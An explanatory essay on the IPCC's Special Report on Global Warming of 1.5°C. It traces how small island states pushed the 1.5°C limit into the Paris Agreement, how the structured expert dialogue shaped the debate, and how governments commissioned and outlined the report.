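# The IPCC Special Report on 1.5°C: assessing a limit that governments had chosen

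## Who sets a climate limit and who assesses it

The *Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (SR15) is a scientific assessment of what the world would be like at 1.5°C of warming, how that would differ from 2°C, and how emissions would have to fall for warming to stop at 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published it in October 2018. The IPCC is an organisation of governments, which commission assessments of climate research from volunteer scientists and approve the results.

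Governments chose the 1.5°C limit themselves, nearly three years before the IPCC's report. They did so under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the climate convention, or UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose member states negotiate climate policy and take decisions at a yearly Conference of the Parties (COP). At the COP in Paris in December 2015, they adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The accompanying decision, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), estimated that national pledges would lead to greenhouse gas emissions of 55 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) in 2030, and that countries would have to reduce this to 40 gigatonnes to stay below 2°C. It gave no figure for 1.5°C, only "a level to be identified in the special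 report", which governments invited the IPCC, in the same decision, to provide in 2018.

Governments wrote the 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement and then asked scientists to assess it. The climate convention does not give scientists the job of working out how much warming is safe for politicians to then adopt as a limit, because scientists cannot define its central term, "dangerous" human interference with the climate, on their own.

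### Why no measurement settles what is dangerous

Article 2 of the UNFCCC treaty (*Full Text of the Convention*) commits governments to stabilising greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by humans). They are to do this soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, without threatening food production, and in a way that lets economic development continue sustainably. The article does not specify a concentration or a temperature. Governments agreed on the 2°C goal eighteen years later, at the 2010 COP in Cancún.

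In its third assessment, *Climate Change 2001* (2001), the IPCC wrote that the sciences can supply essential evidence for deciding what is "dangerous", but that the decisions themselves are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". The basis for the judgement also varies by region, because regions differ in how warming affects them and in their capacity to cope. The IPCC (2007) later extended the point to the narrower choice of which vulnerabilities to treat as "key".

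A more useful account came from Chris Field, who spoke for the IPCC in Bonn in June 2013. The occasion was the first session of the Structured Expert Dialogue (the expert dialogue), a series of meetings at which scientists answered negotiators' questions about whether 2°C was an adequate goal, and whose facilitators ended by suggesting that governments aim as far below it as possible. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) records Field's argument that any assessment of dangerous interference involves value judgements beyond the reach of scientific method. Field suggested that whoever makes the judgement consider four things:

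- the level of impact to avoid
- the future world in which it would occur
- the probability of its occurring
- the people it would affect

On a hypothetical atoll, a ring of low coral islands, the sea now floods the main village about once in fifty years. If oceanographers established beyond doubt that another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise would bring the same flood every second year, would that be dangerous?

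Where danger begins depends first on what the islanders want to avoid. Two neighbours who agree about the oceanography may still choose different limits. One may regard water in the street every second year as a nuisance and think the danger starts when salt gets into the wells, while the other may set the limit at the first flood that destroys a house.

Whether a rise in sea level is bearable also depends on how rich and well governed the country is by then. A rise of 40 centimetres may be bearable if the country can afford to raise its houses and build a sea wall, but may force everyone to leave the village if the country is poor and badly governed. Field made the more general point that wealth, equity, infrastructure and institutions all affect how vulnerable a group is.

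The islanders also face a range of outcomes, because nobody can say exactly how far the sea will rise for a given amount of warming. A one-in-ten chance of losing the wells might be acceptable to someone with relatives abroad and a passport, and unacceptable to someone with neither. Better research can narrow the range, but it can't determine how much risk either person should accept.

The choice of whom to count may matter most of all, because a village of a few hundred people barely affects a global average. Negotiators in the expert dialogue asked why the IPCC rated the present risk to "unique and threatened systems" as moderate when it was already high in many places. The experts replied that adding risks together masks regional differences, and that the current level of warming (then about 0.85°C) could already be unsafe for a village suffering severe impacts. Participants also objected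 that forced relocation is hardly an option for small island states, because it means fundamental changes in livelihoods and cultural values, even though it might count as successful adaptation if only lives saved were measured.

Scientists can offer the islanders conditional findings, which state what follows if the world meets or misses a given limit. An example is "At 2°C the village floods every second year", which is true or false whatever anyone thinks of 2°C as a goal. Governments can therefore choose a limit for their own reasons and still learn a great deal from scientists about its consequences.

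Setting a climate limit and assessing it are not completely separate, though. The IPCC sorts risks into levels such as "moderate" and "high", and the experts at the dialogue explained that authors assign these levels by collective judgement against explicit criteria. Someone has to choose those criteria, so a rating of "high" at one temperature and "moderate" at another includes some evaluation as well as measurement.

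### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, four years before the climate convention existed. The IPCC's role under its principles (IPCC, 1998, amended several times since) is to assess the science of human-caused climate change, its potential impacts and the options for responding, and to support the convention's work. It does not negotiate or set targets.

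The IPCC's members are 195 governments, largely the same ones that negotiate under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). In January 2026 the United States said it intended to leave both (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, 2026). The IPCC responded that participation remains voluntary and open to every UN member, with or without a formal announcement. The governments meet at least once a year, decide by consensus on the budget and the outline of each report, and elect a Bureau of scientists, currently 34, whom the IPCC does not pay.

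Governments decide what an assessment will cover, and volunteer experts write it. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau selects the authors from these nominees and other specialists, aiming for a range of scientific views and a balance of regions, gender and previous IPCC experience.

The authors assess existing research, most of it from peer-reviewed journals, and do no new experiments for the report. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, they must identify differing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who make sure the authors take the comments seriously. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website.

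Authors also have to state how sure they are in calibrated terms, so that a word like "likely" has the same meaning for every author, which it doesn't in ordinary use. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. When authors cannot quantify a finding's probability, they rate their confidence in it from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees.

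Governments rejoin the process at the end to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that opens every major assessment and that officials are likely to read in place of the chapters. For approval, government delegates go through the summary line by line, with authors present, until they agree on the wording. The chapters need only "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having argued over each sentence. In October 2018, the line-by-line work on the 1.5°C report took a week and the whole of the last night, at a session in Incheon, South Korea, with more than 500 participants from over 130 countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018).

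Delegates might use the approval session to weaken a finding they dislike. The main safeguard is that the summary must agree with the chapters, and the procedures provide for the coordinating lead authors, who are responsible for those chapters, to be present to say whether it does. If delegates cannot reach consensus, the IPCC explains the differing views and, on request, records them. However, after acceptance, authors may also make substantive changes to a chapter where consistency with the approved summary requires it, and they must list those changes in writing. Governments cannot easily disown the final text because their own delegates agreed to it.

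### What policy neutrality asks of authors

Under the IPCC's principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. A fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) uses the phrase "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Authors may describe the risks of different futures and the implications of different responses, but they may not tell policymakers what to do.

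For the atoll, authors could write that a wall of a certain height would keep the village dry at 1.5°C and fail at 2°C, what the wall would cost, and who has built similar ones. They could not write that the islanders are owed a wall, or that the rest of the world ought to stop at 1.5°C for their sake. The IPCC's experts followed this rule in the expert dialogue when negotiators asked them to compare the costs and the avoided damage of the two limits. They distinguished the cost of cutting emissions from the net benefit, and noted that cost would not determine whether to pursue 1.5°C.

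Being neutral and not being prescriptive are different requirements, and the difference matters for a report on a political limit. An author can mostly avoid prescribing by avoiding the word "should". Neutrality is harder, because an author who describes one option at length and leaves out the alternatives has favoured it without recommending anything.

Some scholars doubt that a strict boundary between science and policy exists or is desirable. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in a chapter in Part V of De Pryck and Hulme (2022), call the IPCC a political organisation in the sense that national governments design, decide on and approve its reports. They reject the "linear" picture in which knowledge comes first and policy follows, and describe the IPCC and the climate convention as influencing each other. The sequence of events in Paris fits their description well. It doesn't show that political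 wishes shaped the findings, which can be judged only from the content of the 1.5°C report.

### Special reports and the wording of the invitation

The IPCC's main product is a comprehensive assessment every five to seven years. A special report has much the same structure and goes through the same reviews and line-by-line approval, but it covers one issue, usually on a shorter timetable. Negotiators have often wanted these reports quickly. Of the eight special reports that the IPCC published between 1994 and 2005, six were produced in response to requests from the convention or, for the first report, from the negotiators preparing the convention's first COP. The other two covered aviation, at the request of the UN's civil aviation agency, and emissions scenarios, on the IPCC's own initiative.

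One of the six is a fairly close precedent for Paris, because in both cases governments agreed a treaty text before they fully understood what it entailed. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they agreed that countries could count certain changes in forests and land use towards their emission targets, but did not settle how to define or account for those changes. In June 1998 the convention's scientific advisory body asked the IPCC for a special report on these questions, and received it by May 2000.

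In 2003 the IPCC formally gave requests from the climate convention priority over those from other UN bodies. Member governments have since proposed topics too. Germany proposed a special report on renewable energy, which appeared in 2011, and Norway proposed one on extreme events, which appeared in 2012. The convention can only invite the IPCC to prepare a report, and the IPCC's members decide whether to do so. They accepted the Paris invitation in 2016. Lidskog and Sundqvist remark that this invitation defined the task more closely than the IPCC was used to, since it named the temperature.

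In the decision, governments asked the IPCC about the effects of 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and the "emission pathways" that go with it. Warming above pre-industrial levels is the rise in the average global surface temperature since 1850–1900, the period used to represent the time before heavy industry. Natural variations such as El Niño make single years warmer or cooler, so climate scientists usually average over twenty years, and one year above 1.5°C does not breach the limit. The Met Office, the UK's weather and climate service, points out that the Paris Agreement contains no formal definition, and that a twenty-year average would confirm the crossing of 1.5°C about ten years after it happened.

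An emissions pathway is a modelled course of future emissions, along with the energy and land use that produce them. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that humans have emitted, so a pathway that halts warming at any level has to bring net carbon dioxide emissions to zero. The lower the limit, the less the world can emit before reaching net zero.

Many pathways for 1.5°C include an overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds the limit before coming back below it. The return depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it, for example by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide released. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* examines three cases, in which warming peaks at 1.6°C, 1.8°C or 1.9°C around 2060 and carbon removal brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100. In everyday English, "overshoot"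 does not imply a return, so Rogelj, Pirani and colleagues (2026), in *Practical guidance towards consistent use of overshoot terminology*, ask writers to say whether they mean the crossing, the peak or the way back down. They expect warming to cross 1.5°C within the next decade, if not the next few years.

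## How small island states got 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement

Politicians also chose the first temperature limit in climate politics, which was 2°C. In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers, including Angela Merkel, agreed that the global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level. DeSmog (2022) dates the number's entry into politics to that meeting. EU heads of government confirmed the limit in 2005 and 2007.

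When 193 states met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to negotiate a new treaty, the 2°C goal had less scientific support than its reputation suggested. The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord*, the statement of political intent from the meeting, recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The IPCC had described the impacts of warming at various temperatures, but it had not recommended a 2°C limit, and its policy-neutrality rule barred it from doing so. According to the University of Leeds' *1.5°C*, nobody had yet made a full scientific assessment of what level of warming was safe.

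### What 2°C meant to the islands

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) negotiates for island and low-lying coastal countries, and had 42 members in 2009. In about 2008, it commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in Germany, to study the effects of 2°C of warming, to help it decide whether to argue for a lower limit. Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target* quotes a former negotiator for Tuvalu, a Pacific state of low coral islands, who concluded that warming above 2°C "would be disastrous for Tuvalu". Tuvalu decided to support a limit well below 1.5°C.

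In July 2009 the leaders of the major economies, meeting at L'Aquila in Italy, settled on 2°C. AOSIS responded within a day or so at a press conference in New York, recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Alliance of Small Island States on Climate Change* (2009). Dessima Williams of Grenada, who chaired the group, said 2°C was unacceptable because it exceeded the safe threshold for small islands' survival. She called it a cruel irony that the countries contributing least to warming would suffer most from it. She also insisted that 1.5°C was not arbitrary, since studies showed that the risk above it was too high.

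The islands were already suffering at 0.8°C of warming. In a press release printed by the Solomon Times (2009), AOSIS listed coastal erosion, flooding, coral bleaching and more intense extreme weather. Bleaching is a serious problem for a low island because the reef breaks the waves, feeds the population and supplies much of the island's sand. Williams said that research since the IPCC's 2007 assessment pointed to at least one metre of sea-level rise by the end of the century, and maybe two, which would mean "disaster, even disappearance, for some of our islands". Two metres was at the high end, but scientists later told negotiators that at 2°C the sea might rise by more than a metre in the long term, which is still more than many atolls can withstand.

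Williams gave the campaign its slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", at a seminar for negotiators in September 2009. Later that month, the group's leaders issued a declaration (AOSIS, 2009) demanding that warming stay well below 1.5°C, that global emissions peak by 2015, and that they fall by more than 85% from 1990 levels by 2050. The leaders also wanted greenhouse gases to stabilise below 350 parts per million. Carbon dioxide alone had already reached 387, according to Mongabay's *Nations vulnerable to global warming present demands* (2009), so the world would have had to lower the concentration, not just stop it rising. The declaration also called for money, including insurance and compensation funds for unavoidable damage.

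In the declaration's most important demand, which contained no number, AOSIS asked governments to judge any deal in Copenhagen by whether it avoided harm to small islands. Chris Field later told negotiators that a judgement about danger depends partly on whose harm counts. AOSIS had already taken the position that the limit should protect the people who are most exposed.

African governments had a related complaint about the use of a global average. The African Group pointed out that average warming of 2°C would mean 3.5°C in parts of Africa, according to Inside Climate News' *Deal-Breaking Splits Remain over Global Warming Temperature Target* (2009). The average therefore understates the warming in much of Africa. It also doesn't measure damage, and an island surrounded by ocean may lose its drinking water even if it warms no faster than the average.

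### Defeat in Copenhagen, a review in Cancún

At Copenhagen, Tuvalu proposed a new treaty that would run alongside the Kyoto Protocol and limit warming to 1.5°C. Its negotiator asked the conference to suspend all other business until it had dealt with the proposal. Other island states and several African countries, including Senegal and Sierra Leone, supported him, but the conference president, Connie Hedegaard of Denmark, eventually set the proposal aside.

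Much of the open resistance came from other developing countries, which usually negotiate with the islands as a single bloc. Mongabay's *Islands and African nations present toughest treaty yet to combat global warming* (2009) reported that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa worried about the economic consequences. Rich countries had already emitted much of the carbon dioxide that any limit on warming allows, and a lower limit left less for countries that were still building their power stations. Saudi Arabia had a more direct interest, and said it could not accept strict limits on burning fossil fuels, according to DNA India's *Pacific island Tuvalu's bid for tough climate action blocked*.

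The rich countries would not accept a limit below 2°C either, and the emissions cuts they offered were too small to meet even that. Together they proposed to cut emissions by 11 to 18% from 1990 levels by 2020. A leaked document from the UN secretariat put the resulting warming at around 3°C. Tuvalu's prime minister, Apisai Ielemia, told reporters that 1.5°C was his bottom line and that he had come under considerable pressure, particularly from Australia, to accept 2°C.

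By 17 December, 106 of the 193 states had endorsed 1.5°C, which was a majority, but the negotiations required consensus. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) shows that support for 2°C was also broad and that Bolivia wanted 1°C. In an eyewitness account in the Taipei Times (2009), the British writer Mark Lynas describes a last dispute among heads of government, in which a Chinese delegate insisted on deleting the 1.5°C target. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" Lynas plainly sympathised with Nasheed and blamed China for much else that went wrong that night, so his account gives only one side.

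The Accord kept 2°C as its goal and provided for a review by 2015, in which countries would consider 1.5°C. A year later, in Cancún, governments made 2°C the formal goal of the climate convention and required periodic reviews of whether it was adequate. They also agreed to consider strengthening the goal, "including in relation to a temperature rise of 1.5 °C". The first review would run from 2013 to 2015.

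AOSIS had failed to get governments to adopt the 1.5°C limit, but it had put the limit on their agenda, with a deadline. At the 2012 COP in Doha, governments added the expert dialogue to support the review and protect its scientific integrity. AOSIS later reminded other delegations that it had come up with the idea of a technical body to connect the science with the negotiations.

### Seventy experts and a half-unit of risk

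Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China facilitated the expert dialogue, which had four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. It lasted 34.5 hours, according to their slides, *Final report of the structured expert dialogue on the 2013−2015 review* (Fischlin and Zou, 2015). Fifty-three experts gave presentations and another twenty joined the discussion. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, and others came from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank and regional organisations for the Pacific and the Caribbean. Negotiators asked about 260 questions and got more than 330 answers.

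The experts could say much less about 1.5°C than AOSIS had hoped. The IPCC's fifth assessment, which they mainly relied on, rated each key risk for the present, for the near term (2030–2040), and for warming of 2°C and 4°C above pre-industrial levels. It had no separate rating for 1.5°C because few researchers had studied that level of warming. The IPCC's experts offered two substitutes, one of which was to use the near-term ratings as a rough guide, since warming in those years would be around 1.5°C.

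The other was to count in "units of risk". One unit is a move from one level of risk to the next, such as from "very low" to "low". The experts estimated that going from 1.5°C to 2°C would add an average of 0.5 units to each key risk.

That average can hide large increases in individual risks. If five of ten risks go up by one level and the rest stay the same, the average increase is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if two risks go up by two levels, one goes up by one, and seven do not change. The second case could be much worse for people facing the first two risks, but the average would not show this. The islands and the African Group had made the same point about global mean temperature. Experts also assign the levels by judgement, so a step from "low" to "medium" may not be as large as a step from "medium" to "high". The estimate supports the claim that the extra half-degree makes a difference, but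 is too coarse to show how large the difference is.

The experts were more specific about particular places. They judged the difference significant for polar regions, high mountains, the tropics and low-lying coasts. At 1.5°C up to half of the world's coral reefs might remain, sea-level rise might stay below a metre, and most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. In some African countries, staple crops would lose more of their yield than the global average suggested. For agriculture and human societies in general, though, the experts found it hard to separate 1.5°C from 2°C at all. Some of them added that 1.5°C would still leave serious damage, for example to farmers south of the Sahara. (The IPCC's report of 2018 would later put figures on many of these differences.)

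The experts also described the drawbacks of a lower limit. Meeting it would require the same technologies as 2°C, but countries would have to deploy them faster and reduce energy demand sooner, at a higher cost. All the available scenarios involved overshooting the limit and removing carbon on a large scale. Some of the necessary policies might also make it harder to reduce poverty.

### From guardrail to defence line

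Fischlin and Zou condensed the dialogue into ten messages for the UNFCCC's final report. In the best-known messages, the facilitators rejected negotiators' view of 2°C as a "guardrail", a limit up to which everyone would be safe. Warming of 0.85°C was already causing damage that many people could not adapt to, so a limit of 2°C could not guarantee full protection. They proposed calling 2°C a "defence line" instead, an upper limit that governments must defend stringently, while less warming would be better.

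This change of wording shifted the burden of argument. If 2°C is safe, a country that wants 1.5°C has to explain why everyone else should pay for a margin they don't need. But if harm increases with warming even below 2°C, countries that favour 2°C have to explain why the limit shouldn't be lower. This suited AOSIS very well, but it was not an argument for 1.5°C in particular, because the same reasoning favours 1.4°C over 1.5°C.

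Message 10 dealt with 1.5°C directly. Fischlin and Zou conceded that the science on it was "less robust" than the science on 2°C, but wrote that "efforts should be made to push the defence line as low as possible". Nobody knew whether risks rose gradually between 1.5°C and 2°C or jumped at some point, and some evidence from the Earth's distant past suggested that they might jump. Fischlin and Zou therefore suggested that governments "may wish" to aim as far below 2°C as they could, as a precaution.

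The argument is reasonable, but it isn't a finding, because someone who accepted every fact in it but cared more about what rapid cuts would cost a poor country could reach a different conclusion. The facilitators went further in their closing remarks, saying that in their view governments "would profit from restating" the goal as a defence line or buffer zone. They recommended emissions pathways that would keep the option of 1.5°C open for as long as possible. Some of the experts had also told negotiators that a stricter target had value.

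Governments had asked the two facilitators, Fischlin and Zou, for a "final factual report", but the report also gave advice. The facilitators were writing for the climate convention, so the IPCC's rule on neutrality did not bind them, and they warned readers not to rank the views in the dialogue above the IPCC's own findings. Readers soon lost the distinction between the experts' evidence and the facilitators' advice. Webster, for example, described the report as based on the views of 70 scientists and as concluding that 2°C was "inadequate" as a safe limit, although the experts had supplied only the evidence and the facilitators had written that conclusion.

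They ended with a list of gaps in knowledge that included "a broader and scientifically more robust assessment of the 1.5 °C warming limit".

### Bonn, June 2015: what is a report?

Fischlin and Zou presented their work in Bonn on 2 June 2015, and negotiators had until 11 June to agree on what to send to the Paris conference. Hilary Chiew followed the talks for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia. Chiew (2015) reported in *2013-2015 review* that AOSIS wanted a recommendation to strengthen the goal, and wanted the IPCC's next assessment to include a scenario that kept warming below 1.5°C in 2100. The least developed countries and a group of Latin American states also supported a lower limit. The European Union, Norway and Switzerland wanted a substantive decision, whatever their views on the lower limit.

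Saudi Arabia objected that it was not enough for IPCC authors to give their "value judgment", and called the report the judgement of its two facilitators. The objection had some merit, because Message 10 does contain a value judgement and the facilitators had included it in what they called the key findings. China and Saudi Arabia both warned against picking and choosing from the report. China wanted a decision limited to procedure and gaps in the available information.

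In the second week the dispute moved from the report's content to the meaning of the word "report". The convention's rules required the negotiators to "report on their considerations and findings" to the Paris conference, and a lawyer from the secretariat advised that they could do this in any form. In a second article under the same title, Chiew (2015) recorded Saudi Arabia's reply that reporting does not include summarising, synthesising or drawing conclusions. Its delegate asked for a break so that everyone could consult their lawyers about the word.

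On the last day of these talks, Saudi Arabia refused to let the text describe the report as "final" or "factual". China agreed, arguing that each government should judge that for itself. Trinidad and Tobago, speaking for AOSIS, thought the report was both but offered to drop the words. After four rounds of consultations and a six-hour private session, the negotiators agreed on two sentences recording that they had begun to consider the report and would continue in Paris.

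The text that failed in Bonn had also called for more research on 1.5°C. According to *Saudi Arabia blocks drive to tighten global warming cap* (2015), the Saudi delegation argued that endorsing 1.5°C, or even calling for research on its feasibility, implied that 2°C was inadequate and so broke the rules of the negotiation. Other delegates, speaking anonymously, attributed the Saudi position to oil. Even the 2°C goal would require the world to leave about 80% of fossil fuel reserves in the ground, and a lower limit would leave more there. India backed the Saudi and Chinese position, which disappointed campaigners at the Climate Action Network, who had expected both China and India to stand with the most vulnerable countries (*No see! No hear! No say?*, 2015).

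### The bargain in Paris

AOSIS and its allies therefore arrived in Paris with a report they liked but no agreement on what it meant. BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks* reported that, on the opening day, the 44 countries it counted in AOSIS joined other vulnerable states in declaring that 2°C would seal the fate of hundreds of millions of people. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, a wider coalition that included the Philippines, called for 1.5°C the same day. It had spent two years on its own expert review and diplomatic consultations, according to The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target at COP21* (2015).

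Late on the Thursday of the first week, Saudi Arabia and India blocked attempts to refer to the findings of the expert dialogue. King described the island states as "distraught" in *Saudi Arabia, India quash UN study warning of 2C dangers*. The formal review they had awaited since Cancún was not going to deliver the 1.5°C limit, so their remaining chance was in the main negotiations over the treaty text.

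Webster counted 106 countries behind 1.5°C in Paris, the same number Inside Climate News had reported in Copenhagen six years earlier, so the islands' majority may hardly have grown. But their support had spread in other ways. The Latin American group had endorsed 1.5°C in Bonn, campaigners had adopted the islands' slogan, and Christiana Figueres, the head of the climate convention's secretariat, had supported the lower limit since 2011. The dialogue had also made it much harder to argue that 2°C was safe.

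The islands could also refuse to sign. Until the final week the draft aimed at 2°C, according to PBS's *Aspirational Climate Goal Embraced at U.N. Talks, But Not by U.S* (2018), and the vulnerable countries threatened to walk out unless the agreement also included 1.5°C. Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi scientist who advised them, recalled that President Obama at first asked them to drop the demand because it would be too difficult to achieve. They replied that a 2°C limit amounted to telling the poorest people on the planet that the rich would be protected and they would not. Huq was speaking three years later and for one side, but the threat was credible because a climate agreement rejected by the most threatened countries would have been worth very little.

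The result was Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which sets a stronger aim of "holding" warming well below 2°C and a weaker one of "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. Countries that doubted 1.5°C could accept the second aim because it didn't commit them to achieving it. The facilitators had already used the words "well below 2 °C" in Message 10, where they described their buffer zone. After stating the two aims, Article 2 adds "recognizing that this would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". Governments had therefore compared the two limits in the treaty before they asked the IPCC to assess the lower one.

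Later accounts disagree about how much the 1.5°C goal owed to science. France's foreign minister, Barrot (2025), in *Réunion des experts du GIEC au Quai d'Orsay*, told IPCC authors that the Paris goal was built on their work and anchored in their fifth assessment. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, call the goal the outcome of a long struggle led by AOSIS and attribute it mainly to the expert dialogue. Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, trace it to a political impetus within the negotiations.

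Cointe and Guillemot better explain the 1.5°C figure. AOSIS was demanding it years before the fifth assessment came out, and the assessment contained little about that temperature. Barrot's claim works better for "well below 2°C", since the evidence that 2°C was not safe came largely from the IPCC. The dialogue undermined the 2°C limit without establishing a new one, and the islands already had 1.5°C to propose.

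### What governments asked the IPCC to do

The invitation to the IPCC is in paragraph 21 of decision 1/CP.21, which governments adopted along with the Agreement. In a single sentence, they asked for a report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the related emissions pathways. They did not ask whether 1.5°C was the right limit, or whether the world could still meet it. They did not mention 2°C either, although the impacts of 1.5°C are hard to describe usefully without a comparison.

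Florin Vladu, a manager in the convention's secretariat, explained the background at a meeting in Geneva in August 2016, after the IPCC had accepted the invitation. In his slides, Vladu (2016), in *The IPCC Special Report on [1.5 °C]*, he called the Paris limit a defence line that governments had set as "a moral imperative of necessity" and not as a scientific question of feasibility. He closed by saying that science used to inform policy and that policy now directed the focus of science.

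Paragraph 21 may also have been a way to postpone a dispute that nobody in Paris could resolve. Governments had not agreed on whether 2°C was inadequate, what 1.5°C would require, or whether the findings of the expert dialogue belonged in a decision. Requesting a special report allowed them to sign anyway. The island states got 1.5°C into the agreement with a promise of the evidence for it, and the sceptics had three more years before anyone could tell them officially how far emissions would have to fall. Paragraph 17 of the same decision supports this reading, because it does not give the emissions level for 1.5°C.

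Postponement cannot be the whole explanation. The gap in the research was real, and the facilitators had pointed it out seven months earlier. AOSIS itself had asked in Bonn for the IPCC to examine scenarios below 1.5°C, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected delay to hurt its case. Governments also wanted the report by 2018 because they had agreed, in paragraph 20, to meet that year to take stock of their collective efforts before preparing new national pledges.

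Governments set the limit in the treaty but put off finding out what it would involve. Saudi Arabia, which in June had blocked a text calling for more research on 1.5°C, joined the consensus in December on a decision that commissioned such research.

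## How the report was commissioned, written, approved and received

The IPCC had started planning its next round of assessments before the invitation from Paris arrived. In February 2015 it asked governments and observer organisations to propose topics for special reports. Delegates from 117 countries met in Nairobi in April 2016 to choose among 31 proposals, including the climate convention's request for a report on 1.5°C.

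The IPCC's three working groups assess the physical science, the impacts of warming and the ways of limiting it. Their chairs sorted the proposals into nine clusters and recommended accepting the invitation. Hardly anyone disagreed, since the governments receiving the invitation were largely the ones that had sent it. Someone at the meeting put it as "They are Us", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–13 April 2016* (2016).

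Delegates argued much more about how many other reports to take on. Jim Skea, a British co-chair, said that producing three in one cycle was "not necessarily impossible" if other organisations lent staff. The delegates chose three, on 1.5°C, land, and the oceans and ice, and postponed a fourth, on cities, until the next cycle.

### What the IPCC added to the invitation

Saudi Arabia asked that any decision to write the 1.5°C report refer explicitly to sustainable development, eradicating poverty and Article 2 of the Paris Agreement. More than a dozen delegations, including Saint Lucia, Germany, Japan and the United States, objected and urged the meeting to keep the language simple and leave the content for later. Brazil was surprised that anyone would resist mentioning poverty. Saudi Arabia then agreed to compromise wording, which the IPCC adopted and later included in the report's full title.

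The invitation had named two subjects, the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the related emissions pathways. The IPCC kept both and added that it would treat them "in the context of strengthening the global response to the threat of climate change", along with sustainable development and "efforts to eradicate poverty". Nearly all the added wording comes from the opening of Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, so Saudi Arabia got most of what it wanted.

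The addition looks like diplomatic padding, but it changed what the authors had to write. The IPCC's *Outline of the Special Report on the impacts of global warming* (2016), which governments adopted six months later, allotted pages to five chapters:

| Chapter | Planned pages | Source in the commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Framing and context | 15 | Both |
| 2. Pathways compatible with 1.5°C | 40 | Invitation |
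| 3. Impacts of 1.5°C | 60 | Invitation |
| 4. Strengthening and implementing the global response | 50 | Added in Nairobi |
| 5. Sustainable development, poverty and inequality | 20 | Added in Nairobi |

More than a third of the planned chapter pages had no direct basis in the Paris invitation. Debra Roberts, a South African co-chair, later acknowledged that the chapter on sustainable development was "over and above" what the convention had asked for, though the IPCC's outline required it.

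The added phrases meant the authors had to examine what rapid emissions cuts would do to food prices, jobs and countries that live off oil exports, which suited Saudi Arabia. The authors also had to examine what warming would do to the poor and how governments could carry out the cuts, which suited the island states. The phrase "strengthening the global response" presupposes that the response ought to be stronger. Governments had already agreed to that in Paris, but it is a less neutral starting point than the invitation without the added phrases.

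### Settling the title and the comparison with 2°C

In August 2016, 86 experts met in Geneva to draft the outline. They agreed unanimously on the structure but could not agree on a short title. *Outline of the Special Report on the impacts of global warming* (Krug, 2016) lists four candidates, including "The 1.5°C challenge" and "Toward a 1.5°C world". The IPCC's Bureau recommended the plainest, "Global warming of 1.5°C". This was a sensible choice for a body that must not recommend policies, because "toward" would have presented 1.5°C as a goal.

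Governments reworked the draft in Bangkok that October. They merged two chapters on the global response and cut the chapter on sustainable development from 40 pages to 20. In that chapter, they replaced an item on "equity and ethical dimensions" with one on the "distributional impacts" of policies, but they kept a mention of ethics and equity in the first chapter.

The hardest question in Bangkok was whether to compare 1.5°C with 2°C, which the invitation had not mentioned. Tanzania, Chile and Zambia wanted the report restricted to 1.5°C. Britain, Japan and others wanted 2°C in the chapter on pathways, and Saudi Arabia asked for 2°C or higher as a benchmark, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–20 October 2016* (2016). Saint Lucia worried that the comparison would dominate the report, and that readers would learn how 1.5°C differed from 2°C but not how bad 1.5°C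 would be. Delegates settled on "1.5°C compared with 2°C" in the chapters on pathways and impacts, with higher temperatures only where the research supported including them.

Canada asked the IPCC to avoid mentioning national pledges, because governments would probably revise them. The adopted outline does not mention them.

### Research to order

Several delegations in Bangkok, including the United States, doubted that there was enough published research to fill the outline. Their doubt was reasonable, because there were few studies of 1.5°C. Many scientists had thought the limit so far out of reach that studying it was a waste of time and money. Before Paris, hardly any emissions scenarios met it. Livingston's (2018) thesis on the IPCC after Copenhagen, *Climate Science for Policy?*, includes a study of the 1.5°C report aptly titled *Taking Science by Surprise*.

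Because of the shortage of research, governments told the authors to identify gaps explicitly, and researchers started new work that they knew the IPCC would need.

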